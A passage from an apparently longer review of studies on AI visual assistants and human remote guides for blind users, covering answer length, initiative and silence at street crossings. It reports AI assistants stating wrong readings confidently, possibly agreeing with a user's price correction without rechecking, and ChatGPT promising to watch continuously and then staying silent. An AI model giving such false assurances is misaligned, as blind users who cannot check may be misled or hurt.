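Users sometimes welcomed long answers. About a tenth of the diary interactions ended after the first description without a question from the user, and in nearly all of these the user was satisfied. A woman on a plane was delighted to learn that another plane was parked next to hers, which she was unlikely to have thought to ask about. In the lab, participants valued detail about unfamiliar surroundings because it helped them build a mental map. When they were in a hurry to find something at home, they wanted only its location. The right length therefore depends on how urgent the task is and how well the user knows the place, so a length limit alone would be a poor fix. The app had no verbosity setting.

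The app also gave positions within the photo, such as "top left of the image". After one participant explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, the app described more of the objects around her target and where they were relative to it. Her success suggests that the model could already give better directions and that the default instructions didn't require them, even though the product is for blind people.

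The app's mistakes sounded as sure as its correct answers. It gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. It misread the price of a dog bed as $699.90, then corrected it when the user asked whether it was $69.99. The researchers couldn't tell whether the app had checked the photo again or simply agreed with him. Both users caught the error because they already had a rough idea of the answer. A few participants accepted wrong readings of things like microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

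Most of the diary interactions eventually succeeded, by the users' own account. The researchers counted 286 fairly short ones that users called successful, 53 that failed, and 24 long ones, of 8 to 21 rounds, with mixed results. Indirect answers therefore usually just slowed users down. These reports probably overstate the app's success, however, since one woman in the lab told the app that its answer was helpful even though it hadn't been enough for her to find the door.

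### Answers written for people who can see

In *Sighted by Default* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trace several of these faults to one cause, which they call sighted-default bias, an implicit assumption that the user can also see the surroundings. A sighted person can skim a long description for the relevant part, wait safely for a slow reply, and notice when a confident answer is wrong. For a blind user, the same answer is too long, comes late while the surroundings are changing, and is hard to check.

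The idea came from interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people. All seven who had used AI assistants complained about unreliable answers. One said the AI used the internet to fill in parts it couldn't see clearly, and added that "it doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly".

The researchers then built their own assistant, VIA-Agent, which restates the user's goal to itself before each reply, keeps answers short and hedges uncertain claims. Nine blind and low-vision people compared it with Be My AI and with Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese assistant that works on live video. Each person did six walks and three object searches with each system, for a total of 243 trials.

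| Measure | Doubao 10.6.0 | Be My AI 6.10.2 | VIA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with visual wording the user couldn't act on | 89.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Directions that matched the best route | 64.5% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| Replies that correctly identified the target object | 88.7% | 30.8% | 94.2% |
| Median delay before a reply | 2.3 s | 7.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Delay exceeded by one reply in twenty | 7.6 s | 13.9 s | 7.9 s |

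Visual wording in the top row means phrases such as "look at" and "you can see", and references to an object by colour alone, where these didn't help with the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is narrow. Many blind people say "see you later", and an assistant could avoid every "you can see" and still describe irrelevant details at length. The accuracy figures matter more to someone looking for a door. Doubao often gave wrong directions because it connected something in view with information from the internet instead of with the actual place, much as the interviewee had described.

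Be My AI did poorly on the walks, nearly all of which ran past the four-minute limit. But it works from single photos, and its makers state in the terms of service that it isn't designed as a mobility aid. The comparison confirms that a photo assistant is a bad way to find a route. It is fairer to criticize its replies for being wordy and visual.

Delay affects how direct an answer can be, because directions given relative to the user's body go out of date as the user moves. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, someone covers almost three metres during Doubao's median delay and nearly nine during Be My AI's. "The door is two metres ahead" may be correct for the picture but wrong by the time the user hears it. One interviewee wanted obstacle warnings to be precise "to half a second", which none of the three systems came near. Until they do, it is safer for the system to name a fixed landmark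 or ask a walking user to stop first.

VIA-Agent did better than Doubao although its underlying model came from the same Doubao family, which again suggests that defaults and instructions cause much of the trouble. Its trials took about a fifth less time, averaging 91.7 seconds against 116.7. Its success rate was also higher, at 88.9% against 80.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. VIA-Agent's designers also designed the test, and had refined the assistant with two blind or low-vision users on the same two kinds of task, so some of its lead may not carry over to other tasks.

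VIA-Agent follows the "I'm not sure" rule closely. It states high-confidence claims directly, hedges uncertain ones that matter ("I think there might be an object to your right"), and withholds low-confidence ones. This is sensible for identifying a jar, but an agent should need less confidence to mention a hazard. If a dark line on the floor is probably a shadow but could be the edge of a step, the agent should still mention it, because checking takes the user a second and they may fall without the warning.

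### ChatGPT's live video

Live video might fix much of this, because it lets a user ask for a correction straight away. Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released on December 12, 2024. Their eight participants, six blind and two with low vision, tried it on nine tasks, including comparing spice bottles and finding a lift and a sheltered bench.

It did well when the scene was still. It correctly told one man which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When another asked it to read a label, it asked him to angle the bar to reduce the glare. He didn't know how, so it told him to tilt the bar away from the light, which worked. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a 2026 diary study, describes the same split in its review of earlier work, where GPT-4o prototypes handled simple static questions but failed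 when users wanted spatial guidance in changing scenes.

ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear, and all eight participants raised the problem. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her while her camera pointed forward, and the recording showed no staircase there. When she later asked for the front door, it directed her past a seating area to the glass doors. She said she couldn't necessarily see glass doors and asked for a landmark. ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. The second answer worked because she had some usable vision, and a guide who knew that could have given it first.

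The worst failures were false reassurances. A man turning a spice bottle asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It said it would, but stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round, and he concluded that the label was unreadable. Another participant told ChatGPT he suspected it wasn't watching continuously. It replied that it could describe things as he moved, without further questions. When it went quiet after one description as he panned the camera around, he told the researchers, "It's lying to me."

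Deciding when to speak up unasked is a matter of initiative, but a guide who promises to speak up and then doesn't has failed at directness, because the user may take silence to mean there is nothing to report. One woman asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. If she had believed it would, she could have taken its silence to mean that the path was clear. An assistant that can't watch continuously should say so and tell the user when to ask again, for example after each turn of a bottle.

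The app did display a warning against using live video for navigation or for decisions affecting health and safety, but the warning appeared briefly and screen readers couldn't read it.

The study was small and describes a product as it was in 2025. The versions of Doubao and Be My AI in the other studies also came before Google's Guided Vision, whose spoken camera prompts are at least the kind of instruction a blind person can use. Those prompts don't show whether Guided Vision's answers are also shorter and more explicit about uncertainty.

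### The same kitchen, described twice

Suppose a user staying in a friend's flat wants to make tea and points a phone at the kitchen. The kettle is on the worktop straight ahead, behind a mug. To the right, a cupboard door hangs open at head height.

An assistant with the habits that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded might answer: "The image shows a bright, modern kitchen with white cabinets and a marble-effect worktop. On the left is a stainless steel sink beneath a window, with sunlight coming through the blinds. In the centre of the image you can see a red kettle next to a patterned mug and a wooden knife block. One of the upper cupboards is open, showing neatly stacked plates. The overall atmosphere is warm and inviting. Let me know if you'd like more detail."

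A guide who has asked what the user wants might say, "Careful, there's a cupboard door open at head height, just to your right. The kettle's on the worktop straight ahead, about an arm's length away. There's a mug right in front of it, and I can't tell whether it's full."

Everything in the long answer could be true, but it mentions the cupboard only about twenty seconds in, as a detail about plates, and by then the user may have walked into the door. It gives the kettle's position in the picture but not its distance. It also includes an opinion the user didn't ask for ("warm and inviting").

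The guide's answer is half as long and starts with the cupboard, because the user might move at any moment. The mug is also a hazard, but the guide mentions it after the kettle because the user needs to know where the kettle is to understand "in front of it", and because the mug matters only when the user reaches. The guide admits not knowing whether the mug is full, which the user can find out by reaching slowly. The guide leaves out the kettle's colour, but would mention it if there were two kettles and the user could see well enough to tell red from white.

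If the user were thinking of renting the flat and had asked what the kitchen was like, the answer should include the sink, the window, the worktop and perhaps even the sunlight. The guide would still mention the cupboard door first.

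## Initiative: when a guide speaks without being asked

Initiative means speaking, or changing what the guide and user are doing together, without being asked. Suppose a user at an airport wants directions to gate 12, and the guide notices on a departure board that the flight has moved to gate 30. A guide with initiative mentions it at once, because the user can't ask about a change they don't know about.

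Taking initiative is different from taking over. A guide who switches to giving directions to gate 30 without telling the user has probably picked the right gate, but has made a decision that belongs to the user, who might still want to go to gate 12 to meet a friend. A guide can take initiative and still defer to the user, as long as the user sets the goal, hears about any change of plan and can refuse it. A guide can also give orders without taking over. If the user has asked the guide to read a label, "Stop, hold the phone still" is an order that helps the guide do so.

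Researchers who study voice assistants call initiative "proactivity", and much of their work discusses it in general terms. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) examined what proactivity consists of in one small task. They filmed a blind woman searching her blanket for a stain, first with ChatGPT and then with a Be My Eyes volunteer.

### The stain on the blanket

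The woman, whom Rudaz and colleagues call Laura, is Danish, speaks fluent English and needs to know language models well for her job. The University of Copenhagen team filmed her for four hours, at home and on the street, and planned with her which routine activities to record. Shortly before they arrived, she had spilled liquid from a water bottle on her bed, and she couldn't tell whether or where it had stained the blanket. She wanted to try the new live video in ChatGPT's voice mode, so she started with that. When it failed to find the stain, she called Be My Eyes and reached a volunteer, whom the paper calls Morgan.

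The researchers transcribed both searches, timing pauses to a tenth of a second and matching the words to Laura's movements. This let them see what had prompted each remark, especially whether the helper was answering Laura or reacting to something in the picture.

Morgan first said that she could see the blanket but no stain. Laura was feeling the bed with her left hand, and as soon as the hand came into the picture, Morgan told her to feel around and asked where she felt the stain. Laura hadn't said anything to prompt this. As the hand kept moving, Morgan broke off mid-sentence, said "wait" and asked Laura to back up a little. When Laura stopped feeling the bed, Morgan again asked for a better view, then told her to put her hand on the blanket.

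Morgan next set up a shared reference point. She had Laura touch the phone's camera, then place her hand on the bed directly beneath it. Laura could feel where the phone and her hand were, but she couldn't tell which part of the bed the camera showed. With her hand under the lens, she could feel the same spot on the blanket that Morgan saw, so Morgan could give directions from there and Laura could follow them.

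Morgan said "perfect" and told Laura to move her hand to the right. Laura moved her hand, body and camera together until Morgan said "right there". Those words would normally be useless to a blind person, but Laura's hand was already on the place. She scratched the blanket and asked "Yeah?" Morgan could see where she was scratching and confirmed that there was a little spot there. Without that last exchange, Laura might have cleaned the wrong patch.

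With ChatGPT, Laura had done nearly all of this work herself. She had explained that she was looking for a stain and didn't know where it was, and the search then fell into a loop of four steps:

1. ChatGPT reported what it could and couldn't see.
2. Laura moved the phone and pushed clothes out of the way, often while ChatGPT was still talking.
3. She asked again, with a question such as "what about here?"
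4. She held the phone still for the answer.

The loop ran four times. ChatGPT never suggested where to point the camera next or used Laura's hand to work out which part of the bed was in view.

At one point Laura lowered the phone for a closer look. ChatGPT replied that the area still looked clean and that it saw no stains or marks, "so I think you're good to go". It spoke the last words faster than the rest and with a falling tone, as people do when they are ending a conversation. Rudaz and colleagues call a remark like this a pre-closing, because the speaker offers to end the conversation unless the other person has something to add. Laura had to ask again to continue the search.

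"You're good to go" also claimed more than ChatGPT could know, since it had seen only part of the blanket. Morgan couldn't see a stain at first either, so she looked again from a different position. ChatGPT could have said, "I don't see a stain in this part. Move the phone slowly to the left." That would have been more accurate and spared Laura from planning the next step.

### What two recordings can show

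Both searches involved Laura and the same blanket on the same afternoon, which makes the comparison unusually close. But going second may have helped Morgan, because Laura had already moved clothes aside and gone over the bed several times. Morgan may also have been better than ChatGPT at seeing a faint mark. Rudaz and colleagues say only that ChatGPT "possibly" failed because it didn't keep adjusting to what Laura was doing.

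The researchers chose the two recordings as illustrations from two larger collections. One has 20 pairs, each a blind or low-vision person and a sighted person, examining objects together. The other has 11 recordings of blind or low-vision people using technology such as smart glasses and phone apps. Some of Morgan's methods, including saying "right there" as the hand arrives and setting up a common reference point, recur among the 20 pairs, but the researchers consider the collection too small to show how common these methods are.

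Morgan's experience is also uncertain. The paper's summary describes her as experienced, but according to a footnote, her background and familiarity with remote assistance are unknown. Since most volunteers take very few calls, she may have worked out the camera trick on the spot. The method is effective, but the recording alone can't show that it is a norm among volunteers.

ChatGPT might have been more helpful in another conversation. In the study by Chang and colleagues, it gave the man with glare on his chocolate bar the kind of camera advice that Laura never got, but only after he asked it to read the label. Another participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it. A third told ChatGPT that he was blind and looking for an umbrella in an unfamiliar room, but got little useful guidance. He said, "I want it to tell me what to do to help it help me."

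The problem is partly how voice assistants decide when to talk. Rudaz and colleagues explain that most of them wait for a silence after the user has spoken. A hand entering the picture doesn't trigger a reply, even if the model would recognise the hand when asked. Such an assistant also couldn't stop halfway through a sentence because of something new in the picture, as Morgan did.

The study's main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how typical Morgan was. A system that speaks only when spoken to can't do what she did, however well it describes what it sees, because that requires starting and changing remarks in response to the video.

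### Whose idea of what matters

Rudaz and colleagues nevertheless doubt that AI assistants should copy everything Morgan did. They argue that a guide who points something out treats it as worth attention and so imposes a view of what matters. An assistant that could do this at any moment would help steer what people do in their own homes. Blind users would be particularly exposed because they have fewer ways to check or dispute what it tells them. The researchers leave open whether an assistant should react only to the user's own gestures, and whether it should withhold opinions about the surroundings but still interrupt when a car is approaching fast.

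A guide who keeps quiet also imposes a view of what matters. If the guide doesn't mention a gate change, they have in effect decided that it isn't important, and the user never gets a chance to disagree. Unasked remarks do interrupt the user, but an assistant that only answers questions still makes choices for the user, because it has to decide what to put in each answer.

The user's goal is a better basis for deciding which remarks are welcome. "Back up a little" helped with a search that Laura had asked for, whereas a comment on the clothes on her bed would have reflected Morgan's ideas about tidiness. One participant in Chang and colleagues' study wanted the first kind of remark, saying that if the assistant knew he was looking for stairs and saw a sign for them, it should tell him.

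Some useful remarks have nothing to do with the user's request. Suppose Morgan had noticed a stain on Laura's sleeve. Many people would want to know before going out, and Laura couldn't ask about a mark she didn't know was there, though a comment on her appearance could seem presumptuous. A considerate guide would finish with the blanket, then say only "There's a mark on your left sleeve too," and let Laura decide whether she cared.

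Professional interpreters also act on their own ideas of what is good for a user. One told Lee and colleagues that she wanted to phrase things to help users "look good in the eyes of their peers". In a meeting, she might describe how others were reacting to a proposal, because people like to know what the rest of the room thinks before they commit themselves. Many users no doubt want this, but someone who had come to argue against the proposal whatever the reaction might prefer to hear what was on the slide.

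### Choosing the moment

Even a welcome remark can come at the wrong time. On the street, the main difficulty is that speech is slow. An Aira interpreter told Lee and colleagues that he needed some fast walkers to slow down because "words take time to express meaning." A colleague of his adapted to them instead, by talking a little faster and describing things much further ahead.

To estimate roughly how much further, suppose the video arrives a second late, the warning takes two seconds to say and the user needs another second to react. In that time the user covers nearly 5 metres at an ordinary walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, and just over 7 at a brisk 1.8. The guide has to start speaking before the user is that close to the obstacle. But distant objects are harder to make out on video, and a pedestrian 7 metres away may have moved by the time the user gets there. Looking further ahead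 therefore gives more time but makes warnings somewhat less accurate, so it is sometimes better to ask the user to slow down.

Lee and colleagues suggested that interpreters could send a vibration to a device the user wears, which would be quicker than speaking. A vibration could mean "stop" or "left", but the interpreter would still need words to explain why.

The urgency of the task also affects what a guide should say. One interpreter said she tried to work out at the start of each call how fast the user needed her help. When someone is in a hurry, interpreters give directions and describe less of the surroundings. They may say more to a nervous walker. The same interpreter described users who stop after each turn to ask whether they are going the right way. A guide who sees someone hesitate could confirm the direction before they ask. Aira's rule of silence at street crossings overrides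 all of this.

When a user is speaking to an audience, the interpreter has to speak in the gaps. In the presentation where an interpreter supplied agreed key words through an earpiece, she always waited for the speaker to pause, even if the speaker had missed something. If the speaker had already moved on to the next slide, the interpreter would say something like "popsicles, but on the last slide" at the next pause. The speaker could then add that she had forgotten to mention popsicles, as sighted speakers often do. Some users made time to listen by drawing out a word for dramatic effect.

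The pauses were short, so the interpreter planned what she could say in a second or two. When the speaker asked the audience for the common name of Tylenol, the interpreter waited until a man raised his hand, then said where he was and what he was wearing, so the speaker could call on "you sir in the red".

A pause alone would have been a poor cue here. The interpreter knew that the question was for the audience and that the speaker needed to know who wanted to answer it. An assistant that treats silence after a question as its turn to talk might well have answered "acetaminophen" in the speaker's ear.

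Interpreters also talk less when a user is with friends or in class. Their voice may come from a loudspeaker, and even through headphones it competes with the people in the room. Lee and colleagues found that interpreters were mainly concerned with not talking over anyone else. One stressed letting the other people "have their normal conversations".

Interpreters who say less in company may still spend more time on faces and body language, because the user can hear what people say but can't see how they react. One interpreter distinguished between a neutral face, a slight smile and a "toothy smile". Over dinner, "She's smiling" is short enough to fit into a gap in the conversation, while a description of the restaurant can usually wait until the user asks.

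### Calls in silence

Sometimes the user can't talk at all, for example during a lecture, a business meeting or a play. In 2018 Aira had a few hand signals for such calls, which users made in front of the camera:

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A fist when the interpreter answers | The user won't be speaking |
| Index finger moving from left to right | Read the text |
| An "OK" sign | Describe what is in view |
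| A "C" shape | Stop describing |

An interpreter told Lee and colleagues that silent calls were uncommon but worked well. The signals are limited, though. A user at a play can signal for a description but can't specify "only the costumes". Some users also wanted to send text messages.

The "OK" sign gives the interpreter permission to take the initiative and decide what to describe and when, until the user makes a "C". The interpreter must watch for these gestures and respond to them without spoken instructions, so an AI assistant that waits for the user to speak would stay silent for the whole play.

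### Whether newer assistants speak from the video alone

Early users of live video noticed this limit. In December 2024, a blind student reported on AppleVis (2024), a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, that Gemini had described two or three doors at the student's high school and then stopped. The student had to say "go ahead" or "keep going" each time, and thought that using it while travelling could be dangerous. In another AppleVis (2024) discussion that month, a user asked Gemini to say when it saw a cup, "and it worked". That is more encouraging, but the cup may already have been in view when the user asked.

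Google's Guided Vision, from October 2026, offers some of the help that Laura had to do without. MarkSarch (2026), in *Google introduce new accessibility feature call Guided Vision!*, relayed an example in which a user points the phone at a spice rack and asks for the oregano, and Gemini guides the user to it. Gemini gives advice on aiming the camera without being asked, which is a form of initiative, like Morgan's "back up a little".

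Guided Vision seems to show a narrow form of initiative. According to InternetUA, it gives aiming cues when the object the user has asked about is out of the frame. Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* mentions "audio cues" for tasks such as reading a small label or understanding the surroundings. Digital Matters describes a basic pattern in which the user points the camera, asks a question and hears an answer. These accounts leave open whether Guided Vision would react to a hand entering the picture, or mention something important that the user hadn't asked about. Testing it on the spice-bottle task that ChatGPT failed in Chang and colleagues' study would be informative, because the user in that task asks once and then says nothing more.

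Google's warning about obstacles also means that users can't count on Guided Vision for the most valuable kind of unasked remark.

The Visual Interpreter prototype comes closer to speaking from the video alone. Google DeepMind says it reacts to visual changes, but that doesn't show how well it chooses which changes to mention.

AppleVis' *A Guide to the new on-device view assistant for the blind* (2026) introduces View Assistant, a free feature of the Privacy AI app that continuously describes what the camera sees and works offline. With it, the student would not have had to say "keep going" at every door. But initiative also requires knowing when a remark is worth the interruption. Someone using View Assistant while giving a talk would have to listen to it while speaking, or turn it off and miss the raised hand.

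## Safety: who is responsible, and why guides fall silent at street crossings

In-person guides and remote guides work under opposite rules about safety. Wisconsin DHS makes an in-person guide responsible for the blind person's safety at all times, even when the blind person makes a mistake. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT is an Australian charity whose mobility instructors answer calls from Be My Eyes users who are out and about. Its *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026) make the user responsible for their own safety "at all times". The instructors don't talk while users are crossing a road, on stairs, or getting on or off public transport, although these are some of the riskier parts of a journey.

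### Why responsibility moves to the user on a call

The biggest difference between in-person and remote guiding is physical contact. Wisconsin tells in-person guides to check for hazards from head to toe, including carpet edges, and to support a person who trips. At a staircase, the guide approaches straight on, stops with both people's toes at the edge, and has the person take the railing. The guide then goes first and pauses at the end, so the person knows there is one step left. The person learns nearly all of this through the guide's arm.

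A remote guide cannot catch a user who trips. The guide sees the picture jerk and can only ask whether the user is all right, so it would be unfair to hold guides responsible for falls they cannot stop.

A remote guide sees only what the camera is pointing at, so they can miss a cyclist coming from the side whom an in-person guide would see. The user also hears a remote guide's warning a few seconds after the event, whereas they can feel an in-person guide stop.

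Remote guides may also know very little about the user. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT explains that calls through Be My Eyes are anonymous, so its instructors don't know how much a caller can see, whether the caller has a cane, or how well the caller travels alone. If the call drops in an emergency, they can't ring back or send help.

Aira's interpreters know much more about the user. In August 2017, the American Foundation for the Blind reported that the profile on their screens included an emergency contact and whether the user had a cane or a dog. But Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) make users "completely and entirely responsible" for their own safety, so anonymity can't be the main reason for leaving safety to the user. A profile helps an interpreter prepare for a crossing and get help after an accident, but the interpreter still can't see a car outside the camera's view.

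Companies also have a legal reason to put responsibility on the user. Aira's terms limit what the company owes for any claim to the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months. That would have been $312 on the cheapest plan in 2024, and nothing for someone who called only from places where a business paid. This limit may not always hold, because the terms preserve consumer rights that the law doesn't let a company exclude. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) go further and have users give up all legal claims over harm from the answers of its AI, Be My AI.

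The two sets of rules conflict less than their wording suggests, because Wisconsin's cover how guides should behave, while the companies' mostly limit what users can sue for. A remote user makes the decisions and, under the terms, bears most of the loss if something goes wrong, but the guide still has to be careful. An interpreter who announces a walk signal without seeing it clearly has failed the user, regardless of who is liable.

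### What instructors and interpreters owe

Mobility instructors have a stronger duty during a lesson. ACVREP's *Certified Orientation and Mobility Specialist (COMS) Handbook*, from one of the two American certifying bodies, requires candidates to recognise potentially dangerous situations and "intervene as appropriate to ensure student safety". The next requirement is to help students become independent. These requirements can conflict, because a student who never makes a mistake on a street learns less about streets. The words "as appropriate" leave the instructor to judge whether a mistake is instructive or dangerous. Even structured discovery instructors step in when danger is imminent.

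AER's *O&M Specialist Roles, Responsibilities and Qualifications*, from the instructors' professional association, lists "monitoring and safety" among the skills specific to the profession. In a related profession, vision rehabilitation therapists teach daily living skills, and their ACVREP code similarly requires them to take "all reasonable precautions" for the learner's physical safety.

The duty is stronger in a lesson because the student is still learning the skill, often on a street the instructor chose. The duty also depends on the instructor being there. During the pandemic, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 318 instructors, of whom 149 had students learning to travel in residential areas. One said this work "requires hands-on or direct supervision for safety purposes". Many moved to tasks that didn't need a street, and 79 gave families ideas for practising concepts,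 such as comparing a square to a city block.

Aira's interpreters have much less training than instructors. In 2017 they received 20 to 30 hours before working under supervision, a small fraction of what ACVREP requires of instructors. Aira expanded its navigation training in 2024, citing rapid hiring, and considers navigation one of the interpreters' most challenging tasks.

The navigation certificate is Aira's main safeguard against pairing a user with an unprepared guide. A user can mark a call as navigation before it starts, which tells uncertified interpreters not to take it. If the user needs navigation partway through a call with an uncertified interpreter, they can transfer to a certified one or stay on the line. If they stay, Aira has the interpreter explain that they can only describe, so the user can decide whether that is enough. Planning a route through intersections counts as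 navigation, so an uncertified interpreter shouldn't normally be on the line when the user reaches a crossing.

Aira doesn't treat the certificate as a specialism. Corona, whose call in Austin went wrong, would like users to be able to request interpreters who are especially good at navigation. Corona also asks whether interpreters should practise walking blindfolded, or navigate an unfamiliar place guided only by another person's voice. This seems worth trying, if only because interpreters would learn what it's like to wait for a sentence to finish before taking the next step.

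More training wouldn't make the remote guide responsible for the user's safety. The people who answer calls at Guide Dogs NSW/ACT are mobility instructors, and they leave safety to the user too. An instructor can grab a student's arm during a lesson but not on a call.

### How Aira's ban became a default

Aira's first published rule about crossings, reported in the American Foundation for the Blind's 2017 article, allowed interpreters to tell a user that the light was green but not that it was safe to cross. Amy Bernal, then a vice president at Aira, said interpreters were there "to serve as a set of eyes, not as a brain."

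By 2018, Lee and colleagues had found a stricter rule that barred interpreters from speaking or helping in any way while a user crossed an intersection. The researchers learned of it from interviews, so there may have been an exception that nobody mentioned.

Aira's August 2021 terms let users ask for information during a crossing. Aira's later navigation advice, which cites a 2024 survey, explains what they can ask for. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT published its own list in November 2025 and repeated it in April 2026.

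| Rule | Where the guide goes quiet | What the user can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Aira, 2018 | Intersections | Nothing |
| Aira, 2021 | Intersections, car parks and other places with vehicles nearby | Information, in short answers |
| Aira, 2024 or later | The road, from the user's first step into it | Veering, obstacles in the path, distance to the far kerb |
| Guide Dogs NSW/ACT, 2025 and 2026 | Road crossings, stairs, getting on and off public transport | The guidelines mention no exception |

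In its 2026 terms, Be My Eyes tells people not to use the service to cross the street, with either a volunteer or AI, because there are "too many variables". The Australian guidelines apply in addition to those terms.

Aira's change from a ban to a default defers to users by giving them a choice, and it still protects those who haven't thought about the matter. It also removes one of the reasons interpreters gave in 2018 for staying silent, which was that silence respected the user's independence. A user who asks to hear about veering has already decided what kind of independence they want, so any case for refusing has to be about safety.

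The safety case for silence rests on four premises: the user judges traffic by ear, speech interferes with that, the guide sees little of the traffic and sees it late, and the user has the skill to cross without help. If all four hold, a guide who talks during a crossing is more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one.

### Hearing traffic when cars are quiet

The first premise was once safer to rely on than it is now. When mobility teaching began in the 1940s, every vehicle made at least 70 decibels of noise, and people on a quiet street could hear a vehicle from more than a block away. Instructors therefore taught people to cross when it was quiet. Sauerburger, interviewed in Thompson's *Can I Cross the Street?* (2022), stopped trusting this rule in 1989 after blind friends of hers died.

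Sauerburger told Thompson that all vehicles are much quieter than they were before 1970, and that electric cars are as loud as other cars at 20 miles an hour or more. Electric cars therefore aren't the main reason, though slow ones may still be a problem, for instance when one turns across the user's path.

Background noise also affects how far away people can hear an approaching car. In most communities, that distance is more than twice as great in the middle of the night as in the middle of the day. Leaves can muffle the sound, snow dampens it, and a plane or a departing car can hide it. Sauerburger said that at some crossings she could see vehicles long before she could hear them, and she could not work out why.

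Quieter cars make it riskier for the guide to talk, even though they also make hearing less reliable and so seem to give the guide more reason to speak. If the user can hear a car only when it is eight seconds away and needs seven seconds to cross, the margin is one second, and a three-second remark could use it up. The same remark would have mattered less when cars were audible a block away.

The most important listening happens before the user steps into the road. At a road with no lights or stop signs, the user stands at the kerb and listens for a gap in traffic, and a guide who is still talking may mask the sound of a car. The guide should therefore describe the crossing first, say "I'll be quiet now", and then stop talking. Aira's advice rightly offers the description before the user decides to cross, but its default silence begins only with the first step into the road, which is too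 late.

Some users with useful sight watch for cars at crossings instead of listening for them. A guide's speech interferes less with the information they need, though it can still distract them.

### Crossings that a user can't judge

The last premise is that the user has the skill to cross. Part of that skill is recognising crossings where nobody in the user's position could tell whether a car is coming. *Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty* (Troisi and Sauerburger, 2022) describes how instructors can teach this.

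The method compares how long the student needs to cross (the crossing time) with how long a vehicle takes to arrive after the student first hears or sees it (the warning time). If a car could arrive before the student finishes crossing, even though the road seemed clear at the start, the crossing is a "Situation of Uncertainty". If the student can detect every vehicle early enough, it's a "Situation of Confidence".

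1. The instructor times the student crossing the street. The student then imagines crossing it and says when they would reach the far side, until they are right to within about a second. This usually takes five to ten minutes.
2. Standing at the kerb, the student waits for quiet and reports the first sound that might be a vehicle. The instructor starts a stopwatch and stops it when the vehicle passes. Before hearing the result, the student guesses whether the warning time was longer than the crossing time.
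3. After several vehicles, the student decides. One warning time shorter than the crossing time is enough to make the crossing uncertain. Times close to the crossing time also make it uncertain, as does a wide range such as 12 to 25 seconds.
4. The student repeats the exercise at other crossings until their conclusions are consistently right.

The student has to do this for traffic from both directions. For cars in the nearer half of the street, the student needs only about half the warning time, because they are out of the cars' way sooner. If the street never gets quiet, or too few cars pass, the student treats the crossing as uncertain.

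Instructors thank students for false alarms, because a student who waits to be sure they hear a car will report real cars too late, and the measured warning times will be too short.

In one lesson that Troisi and Sauerburger describe, a woman took 10 seconds for her first crossing and 13 for her second, so the instructor used 13 as her crossing time. In a quiet moment she heard a car that arrived seven seconds later, and she worked out that she would have been halfway across. She and the instructor judged that an undetected car was moderately likely, and so was a collision, because drivers had trouble seeing her. At the speed of the traffic, they put the chance of serious injury or death in a collision at 42%. She decided against crossing there.

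A man at another crossing needed seven seconds to cross. When it was quiet, he heard cars 15, 21 and 22 seconds before they reached him, so he could be confident of hearing them in time. But another car was only a few seconds away when he and the instructor first heard it, because the noise of the previous car driving away had covered its sound. He concluded that he could trust his hearing at that crossing only when it was quiet, and only for the time being.

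Conditions at a crossing can change within hours. A blind man and his guide dog died at a crossing outside Philadelphia in 2010. Instructors who analysed the crossing a few weeks later found it uncertain on a Friday afternoon but a Situation of Confidence on a Saturday evening. At the man's request, the city had installed a pedestrian signal for blind people a few blocks away. Troisi and Sauerburger suggest he might have used it if he had analysed the risk, though there's no way to know.

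*Teaching Street Crossing at Streets and Lanes* (Sauerburger and Wall Emerson, 2022), the official position of AER, requires instructors to teach this kind of judgement. It also covers ways to make drivers more likely to yield, such as moving the cane. It leaves the decision to the learner, who should make it knowing the risks.

A remote guide can help with that decision before the user steps off. The number of lanes affects how long it takes to cross, and a bend in the road may explain why cars arrive with so little warning. Aira's interpreters already describe the lanes, whether the crossing slants, and anything in the way at either kerb. They could also use their maps to look for a nearby crossing with lights. If the user decides the risk is too high, the guide can help find a passer-by to walk across with, or a bus stop on the near side. Sauerburger suggests riding a bus to the end of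 its route and back to avoid a dangerous crossing.

Some of the same information is missing at crossings with traffic lights. AER points out that pedestrians can't be certain whether a signal is actuated (timed in response to vehicles or people waiting) without asking the traffic engineer. A guide can't be certain either, but can tell the user that there's a button on the pole.

Many users have never had this training, but the silence rule applies to them too. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT requires callers to rely on the skills they have and encourages those who need more to arrange lessons. A running commentary wouldn't teach an untrained caller those skills, so the guide is right to stay quiet during the crossing. But if the guide realises at the kerb that the caller doesn't know how to judge the traffic, the guide should say, "I can't see enough of the road to help you cross. Shall we look for someone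 nearby?"

### How much a voice gets in the way

Lee and colleagues report that speech could cause an accident by taking the user's attention off the traffic or by overloading their hearing. Both are plausible, but the researchers were recording Aira's reasons and did not test them.

The man in the second lesson heard one car 15 seconds before it arrived, but didn't hear the next until it was a few seconds away, because the sound of the first car receding masked it. A voice from a phone may mask traffic less, since it is a different sound from a departing car, but earphones could make the masking worse. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT advises users to keep the volume at a safe level and avoid in-ear headsets.

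How long the guide speaks also matters. "The crossing slants to the left and there's a planter by the far kerb" takes about four seconds to say, while "left a bit" takes less than one. This difference supports Aira's current rule, which allows short answers on request, more than the complete ban of 2018.

### How far a car travels during a warning

The remaining premise, that the guide sees little and late, is strongest for cars. Suppose again that the video arrives a second late and the user needs a second to react. The guide needs another second to notice a car and decide to speak, and half a second to say "stop". The total is 3.5 seconds, not counting the delay on the guide's voice.

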